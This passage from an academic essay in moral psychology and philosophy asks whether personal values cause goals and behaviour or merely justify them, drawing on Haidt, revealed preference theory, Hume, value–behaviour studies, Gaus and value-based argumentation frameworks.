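### Values as a defence of choices already made

Ben can defend either choice at the dinner, by citing loyalty if he keeps the secret or honesty if he tells it. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994) quotes a similar example from Rokeach, in which a speaker passes off an unkind remark as honest communication. Rokeach thought that people could not rationalise at all without values "to rationalize with".

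The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that moral reasoning in general works this way. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say that it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They say that the siblings will suffer for it, although in the story they don't. Many eventually say that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is.

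If these reasons had produced the judgement, people should have become less sure of it as each reason failed. Haidt concludes that the judgement came first, from a moral intuition, which is a sudden sense that something is good or bad, without any awareness of having worked it out. Moral reasoning, by contrast, is conscious, takes effort and has steps. Haidt compares people who have to defend an intuition to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

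Haidt calls the theory the social intuitionist model because other people have a large part in it. Suppose Ben tells the secret and Anna complains to her friend Carla. Carla immediately feels that Ben behaved badly. If someone asks her why, she searches for arguments that support what she already thinks. She may repeat those arguments to others, and if they persuade anyone, Haidt expects them to do so mainly by triggering new intuitions. Anna's opinion also affects Carla without any argument, because people tend to agree with their friends.

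The model also includes two ways Carla might change her mind on her own. She could reason her way to a different conclusion, which Haidt thinks is rare and happens mostly when the first intuition is weak. Or she could imagine herself in Ben's place, feel some sympathy, and then have to resolve the conflict between this new intuition and her first one. So reasoning does affect moral judgements in this model, but mostly through conversation.

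Haidt offers two explanations for why people reason like lawyers. They want to get on with others, so they lean towards the views of people they like or expect to meet. They also want to protect their picture of themselves and the world, so they examine unwelcome evidence much more strictly than evidence they like.

The Julie and Mark case is powerful, but it concerns a taboo, where feelings are unusually strong. Few people react instantly to an everyday object such as a shower head. Haidt acknowledges this limit and presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He also restricts it to describing how people actually judge, and notes that following intuitions can be disastrous in public policy. The model therefore does not settle whether a value that someone cites after judging is a good reason for the judgment.

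Haidt's account also leaves more room for values as causes than it first appears to. He defines a moral judgement as an evaluation of someone's actions or character against the virtues that a culture expects of everyone. Carla's flash of disapproval may well come from her belief that people should keep secrets, which she learned long before the dinner. Haidt also says that people reason to protect their values and moral commitments, among other things. In those cases, the value is what people are defending rather than an argument they use to defend something else.

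So Haidt's evidence counts against the view that conscious reasoning usually causes moral judgements, but Schwartz never claimed that it does. The disagreement is about whether the value people cite is the one that moved them. Carla might condemn Ben because she values loyalty to Anna, and then cite the importance of privacy, which had no part in her judgement.

Kristiansen and Zanna take a middle position. They discuss the value justification hypothesis, which holds that people on opposite sides of an issue appeal to different values to defend their attitudes. Supporters of nuclear weapons, for example, may treat national security as more relevant to the issue than opponents do, beyond any difference in how much the two sides care about security in general. But they allow that values may have shaped those attitudes originally. A value could then move someone to take a side and later help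 that person defend it.

Psychologists have another reason to doubt that values rest on much thought. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Because these beliefs are rarely challenged, people have little need to develop arguments for them. Most people would agree that equality matters but might struggle to say why. Maio and Olson predicted that people who analysed their reasons for a value would find few and might then change how important they thought it was, which is what happened in their experiments. A truism should also be easier to attack than a belief people have had to defend. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found that people who first prepared a defence of equality were harder to persuade against it.

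The thesis fits well with Miceli and Castelfranchi's idea that a value is an evaluation that has lost its purpose. If people no longer remember what equality is good for, they will have trouble defending it. The thesis also helps explain why values are so useful in an argument. In the Opinion Science podcast episode *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio says that people have few arguments for their values but agree strongly about them in the abstract. They disagree about how to achieve equality, or where exactly it matters. Someone who cites equality can therefore expect the audience to agree without asking for reasons, and Maio thinks this shared ground could help people settle bitter disputes.

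But a belief can have few arguments behind it and still be a strong motive. Many people could not explain why cruelty is wrong but would go to great lengths to stop it. The thesis is a stronger challenge to the cognitive part of the account than to the motivational part. People can hold values as beliefs and use them as standards without having thought them through, but citing such a value then justifies an action less than it seems to.

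How well people justify themselves may also depend on their education. *On the Other Side of Values*, a work of sociology, connects this kind of legitimation with habits of giving reasons that spread with the educated professional classes. It argues that sociologists are too ready to believe informants who can give a proper account of themselves, and too critical of those who can't. If someone fluently explains that they bought a shower head for the sake of sustainability, the explanation may therefore reflect their schooling more than their motives.

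According to the strong form of the view that values only defend choices, values do not motivate goals. On this view, people do cite values to justify actions and legitimise goals, but this is only a description of what they do. The view barely covers how values rank states of the world. Neither Haidt nor Maio and Olson defend the strong form. The more plausible version is that values sometimes motivate people and sometimes only disguise other motives, and that people may not know which is happening.

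### Preferences without values

If people can't reliably say what moved them, it may be better to watch what they choose than to ask them. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, in what became known as revealed preference theory. He wanted to explain how people spend their money without relying on psychological quantities that nobody could observe. If someone buys one thing when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much as the second.

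This explains something only if choices are consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, concerns two different collections of goods, *x* and *y*. If someone buys *x* when they could have afforded *y*, they must not buy *y* at another time when they could have afforded *x*. Write *p* for the prices when the person bought *x*, *q* for the prices when the person bought *y*, and *p·x* for the total cost of *x* at prices *p*. The condition is then

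if *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y*.

For example, suppose a household spends money on showers at home, at €1 each, and trips to the swimming pool, at €2 each. It buys 8 showers and 2 trips for €12, though it could have bought 4 showers and 4 trips for the same money. Then a drought raises the price of a shower to €2, and the pool cuts its price to €1. The household now buys 4 showers and 4 trips, again for €12. This is consistent with unchanged preferences, because 8 showers and 2 trips would now cost €18.

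Suppose showers had stayed at €1, the pool had raised its price to €3, and the household had still bought 4 showers and 4 trips, for €16. It could have bought its original 8 showers and 2 trips for €14. No single ranking in which more is better than less can fit both purchases, so the household would have either changed its preferences or chosen inconsistently.

Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition in 1950 to rule out longer circles, in which someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A person who preferred a chrome shower head to a white one, the white one to brass, and brass to chrome would be easy to exploit. If they started with chrome and paid €1 for each improvement, they would swap it for brass, then white, then chrome again, paying €3 to end up with the shower head they started with.

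When a ranking covers every pair of options and contains no such circles, numbers can represent it. With a finite set of options, each option's score can be the number of options it is at least as good as. Economists call such a score utility, but it measures only an option's position in the ranking. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases passes a version of the no-circles test that allows for ties, the record is consistent with someone always buying the affordable collection of goods with the highest utility.

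The theory is appealing because it can predict sales of shower heads without distinguishing "client" households, which want to save money, from "committed" ones, which want to save water. It also doesn't require the members to understand their own motives or be honest about them, so it avoids many of the worries that Haidt raises. Nor does it assume that people are selfish, since a household that pays to save water for strangers can be just as consistent as one that doesn't. Proponents argue that once an economist knows a household's ranking, adding that the household values sustainability changes no prediction, so "value" names no further cause.

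Whether this is true depends on which predictions one wants. If the city stopped charging for water by the litre, a client household would lose its reason to fit the shower head and a committed household would not, even though their earlier purchases might look identical. The economist can reply by describing the options more fully, as combinations of litres used and euros spent, which gives the two households different rankings. But choosing to look at litres and euros depends on a guess about what each household cares about, which is very close to a guess about its values.

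The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a similar problem with an example. A polite guest takes nothing from a bowl with one apple, because it is the last one, but takes an apple from a bowl with two. This breaks another natural condition, that someone who picks an option from a larger set should also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. But the guest isn't confused, and the economist can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking an apple". If economists could do this whenever a choice looked odd, though, no choice would count as inconsistent. They need to know something about manners to tell that it matters whether an apple is the last one but not whether it is on the left.

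Another weakness is that such a ranking includes the person's mistakes. Pollock's disappointed traveller revealed a preference for travel when she bought the ticket, but the purchase can't show that she was wrong about what she would enjoy.

Someone who thinks that preferences are enough denies that values motivate goals as a separate cause. They also drop the claims about justification and legitimacy, since a person could consistently prefer cruelty. They keep the idea of ranking but replace the separate ranking for each value with a single overall one, which hides conflict between values. A family that argued for a week over comfort and sustainability looks the same as one that never thought about it, if both bought the same shower head.

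### What is in dispute

These disagreements lead to four disputes. One, about motivation, is whether a change in someone's values would change their goals and actions, or whether their intuitions and preferences would carry on as before. Answering this takes experiments that change how much a value matters to people or how readily it comes to mind.

The dispute over justification is partly a factual one about whether the values people cite are the ones that motivated them. It also raises the philosophical question of whether a value can justify an action it didn't motivate. If Ben kept Anna's secret out of laziness and later cited loyalty, loyalty might still have been a good reason to keep it.

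Scanlon and Anderson think the account requires too much ranking, because some of what people value is not a matter of better and worse outcomes. Economists think one overall ranking is enough. The account takes a middle position that requires a separate, consistent ranking for each value, and it has to explain how people combine these rankings when they choose.

The last dispute is about context. Revealed preference theory works best when a person's ranking stays the same across settings, and Sen's guest shows how easily a setting can seem to change it. Schwartz would say that the guest's values stayed the same and that politeness became relevant because only one apple was left. If people's priorities themselves shift with the company and the occasion, that explanation fails, and a list of someone's values would poorly predict what they do next.

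## Whether values produce goals and action

If values motivate goals, someone who comes to value sustainability should adopt different goals and eventually act differently. Schwartz's theory makes part of this true by definition, because it doesn't count a belief that stirs no feeling as a value. Philosophers have asked the stricter question of whether believing that something is good can motivate a person without relying on desire. Psychologists have mostly studied behaviour, either by comparing people who hold different values or by trying to change a value or bring it to mind and then observing what people do.

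### Whether a belief can motivate by itself

David Hume gave the classic argument that belief alone can't motivate action in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Suppose Marta, whose household has the old shower head, believes that an aerator would halve the water it uses. She won't buy one because of that belief alone. She also has to want to use less water, and someone who enjoyed wasting it could hold the same belief and avoid aerators for that reason. According to what philosophers now call the Humean theory of motivation, every intentional action needs both a desire for something and a belief about how to get it.

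Later Humeans use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) to explain why a belief can't take the place of a desire. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective can fix it by changing what he wrote. Desires are like the shopping list, because people try to make the world match them. Beliefs are like the detective's record, because people should change them to match the world. Michael Smith argued in 1987 that having a goal means being in a state that one tries to make the world match, so it means having a desire.

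This argument is less decisive for beliefs about what is good. A high meter reading refutes the belief that "we are saving water" but not the belief that "saving water is good." So Marta might be in a single state that is both the belief that saving water is good and an urge to save it. Humeans reply that two people can agree that saving water is good when only one of them cares about saving it, which suggests that the belief and the urge are separate.

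Thomas Nagel made a different reply in 1970. He accepted that anyone who acts has a desire, but denied that the desire always comes first. If Marta learns in May that she will need Italian in July, she may come to want lessons now because of that belief. A Humean can answer that she already wanted her future to go well. Marta's behavior could hardly settle the matter, since both sides expect her to book the lessons.

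Rigoli proposes that means turn into ends, and draws on research showing that animals will work for a token that came with food in the past, even when the work never leads to food. If values form this way, Hume would be right about where they come from, even if an adult who acts on a value no longer has any further reward in mind.

Many philosophers think that judgement and motive are more closely tied than Hume allowed. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have at least some motive to do it. If Marta said that wasting water was wrong but had no inclination at all to shorten her showers, people would doubt that she meant it. The trouble is that internalism conflicts with two other attractive views. These three claims cannot all be true:

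- Judgements about what is good or right are beliefs.
- Those judgements always bring a motive with them.
- Beliefs never bring a motive without a separate desire.

One can reject the first claim by saying that calling something good expresses a feeling or a commitment rather than a belief, but this leaves little of the cognitive half of the account. Externalists reject the second claim and say that believing saving water is good will move only people who also want to do what is good. Rejecting the third claim makes beliefs about goodness an exception to Hume's rule that beliefs don't motivate without a desire.

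In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith defended a weaker internalism, on which people who judge an act to be right are either motivated to do it or irrational. He pointed out that when people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. If an argument persuades Marta that she should vote for a different party, she normally becomes inclined to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that good people care directly about justice or their friends, and not just about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. But the standing desire might only prompt Marta's new inclination, and she could then come to care about the party's policies for their own sake.

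By contrast, Pincus (2024) argues in *Values as Motives* that values are emotional needs. According to Pincus, Rokeach's generation described values as beliefs partly because psychologists at the time paid more attention to thinking than to feeling. If values are needs, it is easy to see why they motivate people but harder to see how they could justify anything, since a need, like a desire, is not a claim that other people can agree with.

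### When judgement and motive separate

Marta decides that a three-minute shower would be best, but she is still in the shower after ten minutes, though she hasn't changed her mind. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why it is puzzling. It seems that people do what they most want when they are free to, and that they most want to do what they judge best. These two principles imply that nobody freely acts against their judgement, yet people do so every day. Davidson kept both principles and argued that weak-willed people judge one act better in the light of all their reasons, but fail to draw the further conclusion that it is simply better. A more common response is to drop the second principle and accept that people can most want to do something they don't judge best.

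Weakness of will is a weak objection to the account, because a value can motivate someone even when a competing motive is stronger. Marta still felt some pull towards turning off the tap, and she may regret the long shower afterwards.

Michael Stocker described a harder case in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). Tiredness, illness, despair or depression can take away people's interest in pursuing what is good, even though they see it as clearly as before. Stocker also imagines a politician who once worked hard to relieve suffering and still knows how much good he could do, but no longer cares to do it. In these cases the motive has disappeared, rather than being defeated by a stronger desire.

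Smith can reply that depression is a form of irrationality, so his weaker internalism allows for it. The reply would be more convincing with an independent test of irrationality, because otherwise any missing motive could be called irrational. Schwartz's definition has a different problem, because if a value includes feeling, Marta stops valuing sustainability when depression numbs her for a winter. Yet she might say all winter that she still valued it, and she wouldn't need to be persuaded again when she recovered. It seems better to say that a value includes a disposition to feel and act, which illness can block. Scheffler's conditions for valuing already allow for this, since they require only that a person be prone to certain emotions.

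Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) examines the opposite case, in which people want something they don't value. Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash the racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a good that is outweighed by the bad, yet the urge may be stronger than any other he has at that moment. Watson therefore distinguishes a person's valuational system, which produces judgements about what is best to do, from their motivational system, which moves them to act, and holds that someone acts freely when the two agree.

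Watson did not think the two systems could separate completely, because someone who is never moved by a supposed value doesn't really hold it. He later accepted that people can pursue something wholeheartedly without judging it best, much as Kubala's Rafael does with football. Both cases count against identifying values with needs, as Pincus does, or inferring them from choices, as revealed preference theory does. The squash player's urge may be strong, and he may even act on it, but it isn't one of his values.

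Stocker's case rules out the strongest version of the account, on which believing that something is good is always enough to give a person a goal. Defining values as beliefs plus feelings is compatible with Hume, but it implies that people lose their values whenever they feel flat. All of these cases are consistent with a weaker version, on which holding a value tends to move people towards certain goals when nothing blocks it. This version leaves open whether belief or desire moves them. Experiments are needed to determine how strong the tendency is and what blocks it.

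### What people with different values do

Most of the evidence is correlations between how people rate a value and how often they do things that express it. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and 1 means there is a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in behaviour that differences in values statistically account for, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

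Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared all ten of Schwartz's values with everyday behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

Fischer (2017), in *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values*, suggests that social pressure helps explain the low position of benevolence, even though most people rate it highly. One item in this research asks about lending things to neighbours, which people may do because neighbours expect it, even if they don't care much about benevolence. Nobody expects them to go skydiving, so the people who do are mostly those who value excitement. A value can therefore matter a great deal to some people's behaviour and still predict that behaviour poorly across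 people in general, if others do the same thing to keep up appearances.

In 2013, Fischer and Diana Boer tried to combine the existing research on values, attitudes and behaviour, but too few studies had examined the same behaviour, so they could analyse only the link between values and attitudes. A newer meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, covers only behaviour that helps or harms other people, where there are more studies to combine.

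Recent work has looked for conditions under which the link is stronger. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, suspected that a single correlation for a whole sample hides differences between people. In a large and varied sample, they found that a value was more closely related to behaviour among people who rated it as highly important than among those who didn't. This held even for behaviour under tight practical constraints, such as the share of their spending that people devoted to clothes and shoes. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) reports the same pattern for later behaviour, including donations to charity by people who value tradition or universalism.

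In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, Nezlek (2024) had 1,655 university students choose how to divide points with another person. Students who chose cooperative divisions scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity. Those who tried to get more for themselves, or to beat the other person, scored higher on hedonism, achievement and power. The two groups of values lie largely on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, as the theory predicts. The measure records choices rather than students' descriptions of their own habits, though these choices demand little of them.

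Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) report the least encouraging results in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*. They used three Dutch surveys and two questionnaires about moral values, such as care, fairness and group loyalty, which partly overlap with Schwartz's list. They controlled for gender, age and education.

| Sample | Behaviour | What general moral values added |
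|---|---|---|
| 2,320 adults | Volunteering; caring for someone informally | No significant relation to either |
| 1,396 people, mostly young and highly educated | Following Covid-19 rules on hygiene, visits and distancing | 1.3% to 2.7% of the differences in behaviour |
| 2,379 adults | Eating chicken; eating meat substitutes | No relation to chicken; a coefficient of 0.07 for substitutes |

The coefficients are standardised, so 0.07 means that people whose values scored one standard deviation higher ate meat substitutes only 0.07 standard deviations more often. In the third survey, van den Berg and colleagues also asked about care and fairness towards animals specifically. These animal values had a coefficient of 0.23 for meat substitutes, and the general values were no longer significant once the model included them. The coefficient of the animal values for chicken was only −0.07, but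 people who give up beef for moral reasons may eat more chicken, so chicken consumption is not a very good test.

Van den Berg and colleagues attribute the weak results to the stages between a general value and an act. Someone has to notice that the value is relevant, judge what it requires when other values also matter, decide to act on that judgement, and then carry it out. The process can fail at any stage. More specific questions give stronger results because they already cover some of these stages. For example, someone who says that society has a duty to promote animal welfare has already noticed that fairness applies to animals. But a belief about animals in particular is close to an attitude, so the stronger results support a theory about broad values less than they may seem to.

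The account also makes a claim about goals, but most of these studies measured behaviour. Values could affect people's goals quite strongly and still have little effect on their behaviour, because people often fail to do what they intend. Fischer cites a study by Rhodes and de Bruijn in which 46% of 3,899 people did not follow through on their intentions to exercise, and a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran that found a correlation of 0.18 between intentions and behaviour across 47 experimental tests. Suppose a value correlated 0.5 with a goal, the goal correlated 0.18 with behaviour, and the value affected behaviour only through the goal. In a simple linear model, the value would then correlate 0.09 (0.5 × 0.18) with behaviour.

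### Changing a value or bringing it to mind

Experiments can show more than correlations because the researchers decide who receives the treatment. Rokeach ran some of the earliest experiments on values in the late 1960s. He asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 values, then showed some of them that students there ranked freedom first on average and equality eleventh. He suggested to them that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and showed them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher. A control group ranked the values without seeing the comparisons.

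Months later, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, wrote to students from both groups inviting them to join. More than twice as many joined from the group that had seen the comparisons as from the other group. Students had to act and spend money to join, and nothing in the invitation linked it to the experiment.

Rokeach called the method self-confrontation and thought it worked by making people dissatisfied with themselves. That makes its effect hard to interpret. The session may have made equality more important to the students, but it also implied that they were selfish and told them what other people thought. Some may have joined more because they didn't want to be selfish than because they cared about equality. In 1979, Rokeach and colleagues tried a similar method outside the classroom, with a half-hour television programme called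 *The Great American Values Test*. Viewers who watched it without interruption later gave more to causes related to its themes than people who hadn't watched. But people had chosen whether to watch, so the comparison was weaker.

Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, tested whether values need to come to mind before they affect a choice. In one part of the research, they primed environmental values, bringing them to mind indirectly before participants chose between products. Participants paid more attention to environmental information, gave it more weight and made greener choices only when these values had been brought to mind and were central to how they saw themselves.

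That condition helps rule out the possibility that the reminder worked by hinting at what the researchers wanted, since a hint should also have affected participants who cared little about the environment. Verplanken and Holland similarly found that directing people's attention to themselves led those with central altruistic values to donate in line with those values. But the researchers could not randomly assign how central a value was to each participant, and people who build their identity around the environment may also know more about it and have greener habits. Other psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming effects, so large new replications of these studies would be useful.

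A song or a film can also activate a value that matters little to someone, according to the review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*. Marta's brother might feel briefly enthusiastic about the rainforest after a documentary but still take a long shower. Even an important value may not affect a choice that seems unrelated to it. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, reports that loyalty and respect for authority are associated with greater trust in government when people are thinking about defence, but not about health care.

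Maio and colleagues (2001) tried to strengthen the link between values and action by having people think about why a value matters. Participants who considered their reasons for valuing equality then treated their own group and another group more equally than participants who had only been reminded of the value. Most people have few ready arguments for their values, so the exercise may have supplied some. It may also have helped participants see what equality required in the upcoming task. Because they came up with their reasons before they acted, the result counts against the idea that reasons for a value are useful only as excuses.

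*How Do Values Affect Behavior?* (Sagiv and Roccas, 2021) groups the possible routes from values to action under three headings: accessibility, interpretation and control. Accessibility concerns how readily a value comes to mind, as in the priming experiments. Interpretation concerns what people take a situation or action to mean, so one member of a household may see a shower as comfort while another sees the same shower as waste. Control concerns whether people can direct their own behaviour. A tenant whose landlord forbids changes to the plumbing has less control, as does someone who showers half asleep.

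*Linking self-transcendence values to classroom prosocial behavior* (2025) gives an example of the second route. In fourth grade, 395 children reported how much they valued the welfare of others. Teachers rated the children's helpfulness during fifth grade and again at its end. Children who valued others' welfare more became more helpful over the year, partly because they were more likely to see their teachers as supporting their independence. The study measured values before helpfulness and used teachers' ratings rather than the children's own. But it did not assign values at random, so a warm family might explain the children's values, their view of their teachers and their helpfulness.

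### Other explanations for the link

When people report both their values and their behaviour, the same habits of answering can affect both reports. Someone who has just said that helping others is very important may not want to admit that they rarely do it. Fischer notes that people's values correlate consistently less with others' reports of their behaviour than with their own reports. But observers can't see everything, such as whether a friend studies late at night, and because friends often share values, they may notice the behaviour they like. So self-reports probably make the link between values and behaviour look too strong, while observers' reports may make it look either too strong or too weak.

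In two of the three surveys by van den Berg and colleagues, people answered the questions about values and behaviour on separate occasions. General values had almost no relation to behaviour in those two, and a slightly stronger one in the other survey, where people answered everything at once. This difference is only weak evidence that a wish to seem consistent inflated the correlations, because the surveys also covered different behaviours.

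Behaviour can also come before values. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1972 that people partly learn what they think by watching what they do, as an outsider would. If Marta has taken short showers for years without anyone making her, she may conclude that she values sustainability. Fischer cites an experiment by Mogan-Naidu in which 40 people either did a breathing exercise together or solved puzzles. Afterwards, the breathing group gave more importance to values such as tradition and conformity, and less to self-direction. The experiment was small, but a study of 137 people at a religious festival also found that values shifted gradually over 11 days, from self-centred ones towards concern for others.

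Fischer thinks that the direction of influence between values and behaviour may change as people grow up. Small children act on temperament and on what adults reward, and form their values partly by noticing what they do. Once those values become part of how people see themselves, they can guide long-term choices, such as training as a nurse, becoming vegetarian or joining a political party. Fischer expects values to have less influence on daily routines, which depend more on habit and convenience. In support of this, Eyal and colleagues found that values were more relevant to people's intentions for the distant future than for the near future.

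Norms and habits can also produce behaviour that seems to come from a value. A resident of a city with strict water rules may take short showers to avoid a fine, and continue out of habit after the rules end, without ever caring about saving water. The same action can also serve different values. If some households buy water-saving shower heads for sustainability and others buy them to save money, a survey that combined the two groups would find only a weak relation between valuing sustainability and buying the shower heads, even if sustainability fully explained the purchase in half of the homes.

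*Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* offers a partial solution by relating a behaviour to the whole structure of values, not just the most obvious value. If people who buy water-saving shower heads score high on universalism and low on power, concern for others is a likely motive. If they score high on power, which includes control over money, thrift is more likely. This method can identify the usual motive in a group, but not a particular buyer's motive.

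### How to separate a value from a habit or a norm

A better experiment would change the value and the norm independently and measure what people do. Researchers could recruit several hundred households with digital water meters and record their water use for a few months. Half of the households, chosen at random, would think and write about why saving water matters. The rest would spend the same time writing about an unrelated value, such as creativity, so that any difference could not be due to attention from researchers. Half of each group would also receive a letter saying that most of their neighbours had cut their water use.

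Write *Y* for the average change in a group's weekly water use. The first subscript is 1 if the group did the exercise on saving water and 0 if it did the other one, and the second is 1 if it received the letter and 0 if it didn't. The average effect of the exercise is then

½[(*Y*<sub>11</sub> − *Y*<sub>01</sub>) + (*Y*<sub>10</sub> − *Y*<sub>00</sub>)].

Each difference is between households that had the same information about their neighbours, so the letter's effect cancels out. If the exercise had an effect only among households that also received the letter, the two differences would be unequal, and the value would seem to need social support to produce action.

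The researchers could test the role of habit by recruiting both settled residents and people who have just moved house, who have to form new routines. They would divide both groups in the same way. If the exercise changed the movers' water use but not the residents', that would suggest that old habits were keeping the residents from changing. Asking everyone about their goals soon after the exercise would also help to distinguish people who never formed the goal from those who formed it and failed to act on it.

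The researchers would still have to show that the exercise worked by changing the value. They could measure how important sustainability was to each person before and after, and follow the households for a year without mentioning the exercise again. They could also look at private behaviour that the exercise never mentioned, such as how warm people keep their homes. People who had come to care more about sustainability might turn down the heating, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to please the researchers.

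## Whether values justify what people do or only excuse it

An experiment with water meters could show that people use less water once they come to value sustainability, but not that they are right to use less. Whether a value can justify an action depends on what "justify" means, and the word has at least three easily confused meanings.

Suppose a landlord called Karl values racial purity and refuses to rent a flat to a mixed-race couple. Most of his neighbours share this value, so when one of them asks why the flat is empty, his explanation satisfies her. The refusal also seems acceptable to Karl, who thinks of himself as a man of principle. But nothing about the couple's race counts in favour of turning them away, so Karl has only a motivating reason, racial purity, and no normative reason for what he did.

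People can also have a good reason for doing something even if others would reject that reason and they feel guilty themselves. Karl's sister might secretly put the couple up in her spare room. She has a good reason, because they need somewhere to live, but her neighbours would reject it, and she may feel guilty about betraying her family's values.

Someone who offers an excuse, by contrast, admits that the act was wrong but denies deserving much blame for it. If people say that Karl's upbringing partly excuses him, as they might, they are treating his value as part of what needs excusing.

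"Values justify actions" is plainly true as a description of how people defend what they do. The stronger claim, that values make actions justified, requires some link between valuing a thing and having reasons that other people ought to accept.

### From valuing to justification

The philosopher Gerald Gaus tried to supply that link in *Value and Justification* (1990). He starts from the idea that to value something is to be disposed to feel certain emotions about it. Emotions are about things, so they can be appropriate or inappropriate. Fear of a spider, for example, is inappropriate if the spider is harmless. According to a 1991 review of the book in the journal *Choice*, Gaus concludes that value judgements can be true or false, and not just true for one person and false for another. He also concludes that they are impersonal, so if sustainability is good, it isn't good because it is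 Marta's value.

Gaus then argues that people's values already presuppose a commitment to morality. On his view, acting morally is neither a way to get as much as possible of what one values nor something reason demands regardless of what one values. Friendship suggests how this might work. Ben trusts Anna and would resent it if she betrayed him. His resentment makes sense only if he thinks she owes him better, and he can hardly think so while denying that he owes her anything. If he gave up the moral standpoint, he would have to give up much of the friendship too.

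The first part of the argument handles Karl's case well. His attachment to racial purity rests on false beliefs about what happens when races mix, so the fear and pride that go with it are inappropriate, and his value judgement is false. But this means that the truth of a value judgement is what justifies an action. Karl's sister may never have thought of hospitality as one of her values, but she has as good a reason to take the couple in as someone who has cherished it for years.

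The second part is less successful. Karl has friends, and he resents people who cheat him, so he must think he owes reasons to somebody, but it doesn't follow that he owes them to the couple. If he treats only people of his own race as moral equals, he may keep the same friendships and resentments. Gaus could reply that this restriction rests on the same false beliefs about race, and I think most readers would agree, but that reply depends again on which emotions are appropriate, not on what valuing presupposes.

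Gaus's later work relies more on public justification, the requirement that society's moral and political rules be justified to each person. *Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus* presents this requirement as the key to preserving moral relations among people who disagree about values. The couple could then reject Karl's rule no matter how well it fitted his outlook. But according to *Review of Gaus, Justificatory Liberalism*, Gaus also came to hold that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs, so what is justified to one person may not be to another. This causes trouble in Karl's town, because a rule against discrimination would have to be justified to Karl as well.

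Gaus's theory therefore supports the claim that a value can justify an action if the value is worth holding, but holding a value sincerely, as Karl does, does not make it worth holding.

### How an argument from values works

Computer scientists who study argument have worked out the second meaning of "justify", acceptability to an audience, in much more detail. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon start from the view of the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca that an argument's acceptability depends partly on its audience. They add John Searle's point that perfectly rational people with perfect information would agree about the past, because there is only one, but could still disagree about what to do, because many futures are possible and they may want different ones.

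Reasoning about what to do also has gaps that reasoning about facts does not. In an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, someone has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get them there, and so they decide to catch it. Both premises can be true and the decision still a poor one, since there may be a better train or something more important to do than go to London. To compare the options, the traveller has to ask why being in London matters. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add values to the pattern. An argument for an action has five parts, which for Marta's household might be:

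1. In these circumstances (showers use 432 litres a week),
2. we should do this action (fit the new shower head),
3. to reach this new state (showers use 216 litres a week, and the household has €20 less),
4. which achieves this goal (halving the water used for showers),
5. which promotes this value (sustainability).

The new state covers everything that would change, including the lost €20, whereas the goal is only the part the household wants.

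Anyone who disagrees can challenge the argument with one of seventeen critical questions. Some are about facts, such as whether the showers use that much or whether the shower head would halve it. Others are about whether there is another way to reach the goal, whether the action would harm the same value or a different one, and whether it would rule out something better. The last question, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon added later, is whether other people might act in a way that changes the result. For example, Marta's teenage son might start taking showers twice as long.

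The question that matters for Karl is the sixteenth, "Is the value indeed a legitimate value?" In ordinary conversation, this could start a long argument about race, but in the formal version it becomes whether the value belongs to the model's set of values, *V*. If the person who built the model included racial purity, Karl's argument passes. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, openly assumes that every value in the debate has force for everyone involved. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, apply a similar method to whole plans, such as a robot's route to a pharmacy, and also take the values as given.

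What the method does add is a rule for deciding which arguments survive. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. In Dung's system every attack by an accepted argument succeeds. Bench-Capon labels each argument with the value it promotes and lets the audience rank the values. Then

*A* defeats *B* for an audience if *A* attacks *B* and the audience does not rank *B*'s value above *A*'s.

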